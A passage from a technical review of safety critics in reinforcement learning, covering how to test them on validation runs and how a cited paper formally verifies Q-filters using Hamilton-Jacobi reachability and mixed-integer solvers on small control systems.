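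Testing complete runs avoids several of these problems, because the runs include the search, the selection rule and the states they lead to. SEVI calibrates on 100 validation runs, and CSC adjusts its threshold to the failures in the previous round of training. But it takes many runs to show that failures are rare. If none of 100 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A designer who tries several thresholds on the same runs and keeps the best also needs fresh runs to test it, because choosing the best result tends to make the threshold look safer than it is.

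*Safe-Support Q-Learning* tests its critic on CartPole with a check that could also be used for safety critics. It compares the critic's highest score in a state with the return the system collects by acting on that score. For the paper's own method, the two agreed closely in four of the six settings, but the scores were inaccurate in the two settings with an estimated behaviour policy and continuous actions. The competing methods' scores were often too high, too low or nearly constant. The critic estimates reward, but the check covers the actions selected, which is where a safety critic most needs testing.

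### Proving that the accepted set is safe

A proof covers every action in the accepted set, so it also covers whichever one the search selects. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* gives two conditions that together make a critic a valid filter. For a reachability critic where higher is safer, with safety margin $g$ and dynamics $f$, they are:

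- If $Q(s,a)\ge0$, then $g(s)\ge0$. The critic accepts no action in a state that is already a failure.
- If $Q(s,a)\ge0$, then some action $a'$ has $Q(f(s,a),a')\ge0$. Every accepted action leads to a state with another accepted action.

If both hold everywhere, a controller that always executes an accepted action never reaches a failure state. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller picks the action, so searching harder can't make the controller unsafe.

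A mixed-integer solver checks the conditions by looking for a counterexample, such as a state and action that the critic accepts even though the margin is negative. The solver treats each ReLU neuron as on or off, as in the exact maximisation described earlier. For the second condition, it tests only the action chosen by the policy trained alongside the critic, which avoids a search over $a'$ inside the search for counterexamples. At run time, adding the verified policy's action to the candidates guarantees that at least one passes.

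Before this final check, the paper trains the critic on counterexamples from a quicker test, which uses an optimistic limit on the best score in the next state. If the test fails even with this limit, the violation is real. Training then makes the critic stricter about the action that caused the violation or more lenient about the next state, while the first condition keeps it from accepting states that have already failed.

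This process tends to shrink the accepted set until it is empty. To counter this, the paper uses a network that multiplies the outputs of two branches, one taking the state as input and the other taking both the state and the action. The table gives the size of the accepted set after training on counterexamples and after the final proof.

| System | Trained on counterexamples | Verified | Verified, ordinary network |
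|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Double integrator in two dimensions | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Unicycle | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two-joint robot arm | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 |

The final proof removed between 10% and 33% of the set. On the double integrator, the verified set was visibly smaller than the exact one. Before this process, the critics wrongly accepted some hazardous states, including on the double integrator, but the verified critics did not. The comparison with the ordinary network is harder to interpret because the paper describes that network as two layers of 32 neurons with 6,144 parameters, while a network of that shape and input size has only about 1,300.

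In these systems, the state and action together have only three to six numbers, and each branch of the critic has two layers of 32 neurons, for 2,560 parameters in total. A common critic with two layers of 256 neurons has four times as many on/off choices, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with that number. The paper leaves high-dimensional systems to future work.

The second condition also contains the dynamics $f$. The filter runs without a model, but the proof needs one, and all four test systems have known equations. Where the dynamics are unknown, one could verify against a learned model $\hat f$ and leave room for its error. If the model's prediction is never off by more than $e$, and the critic's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, it is enough to show that

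$$Q(\hat f(s,a),a') \ge L\,e$$

for some $a'$. Kwon and colleagues' one-step bound loses a term of the same form, the product of the critic's steepness and the model's prediction error. The difficulty is in establishing $e$. Test data can show how large the model's errors were on the transitions someone recorded, but the proof needs a limit that holds for every accepted action, including those that nobody has tried.
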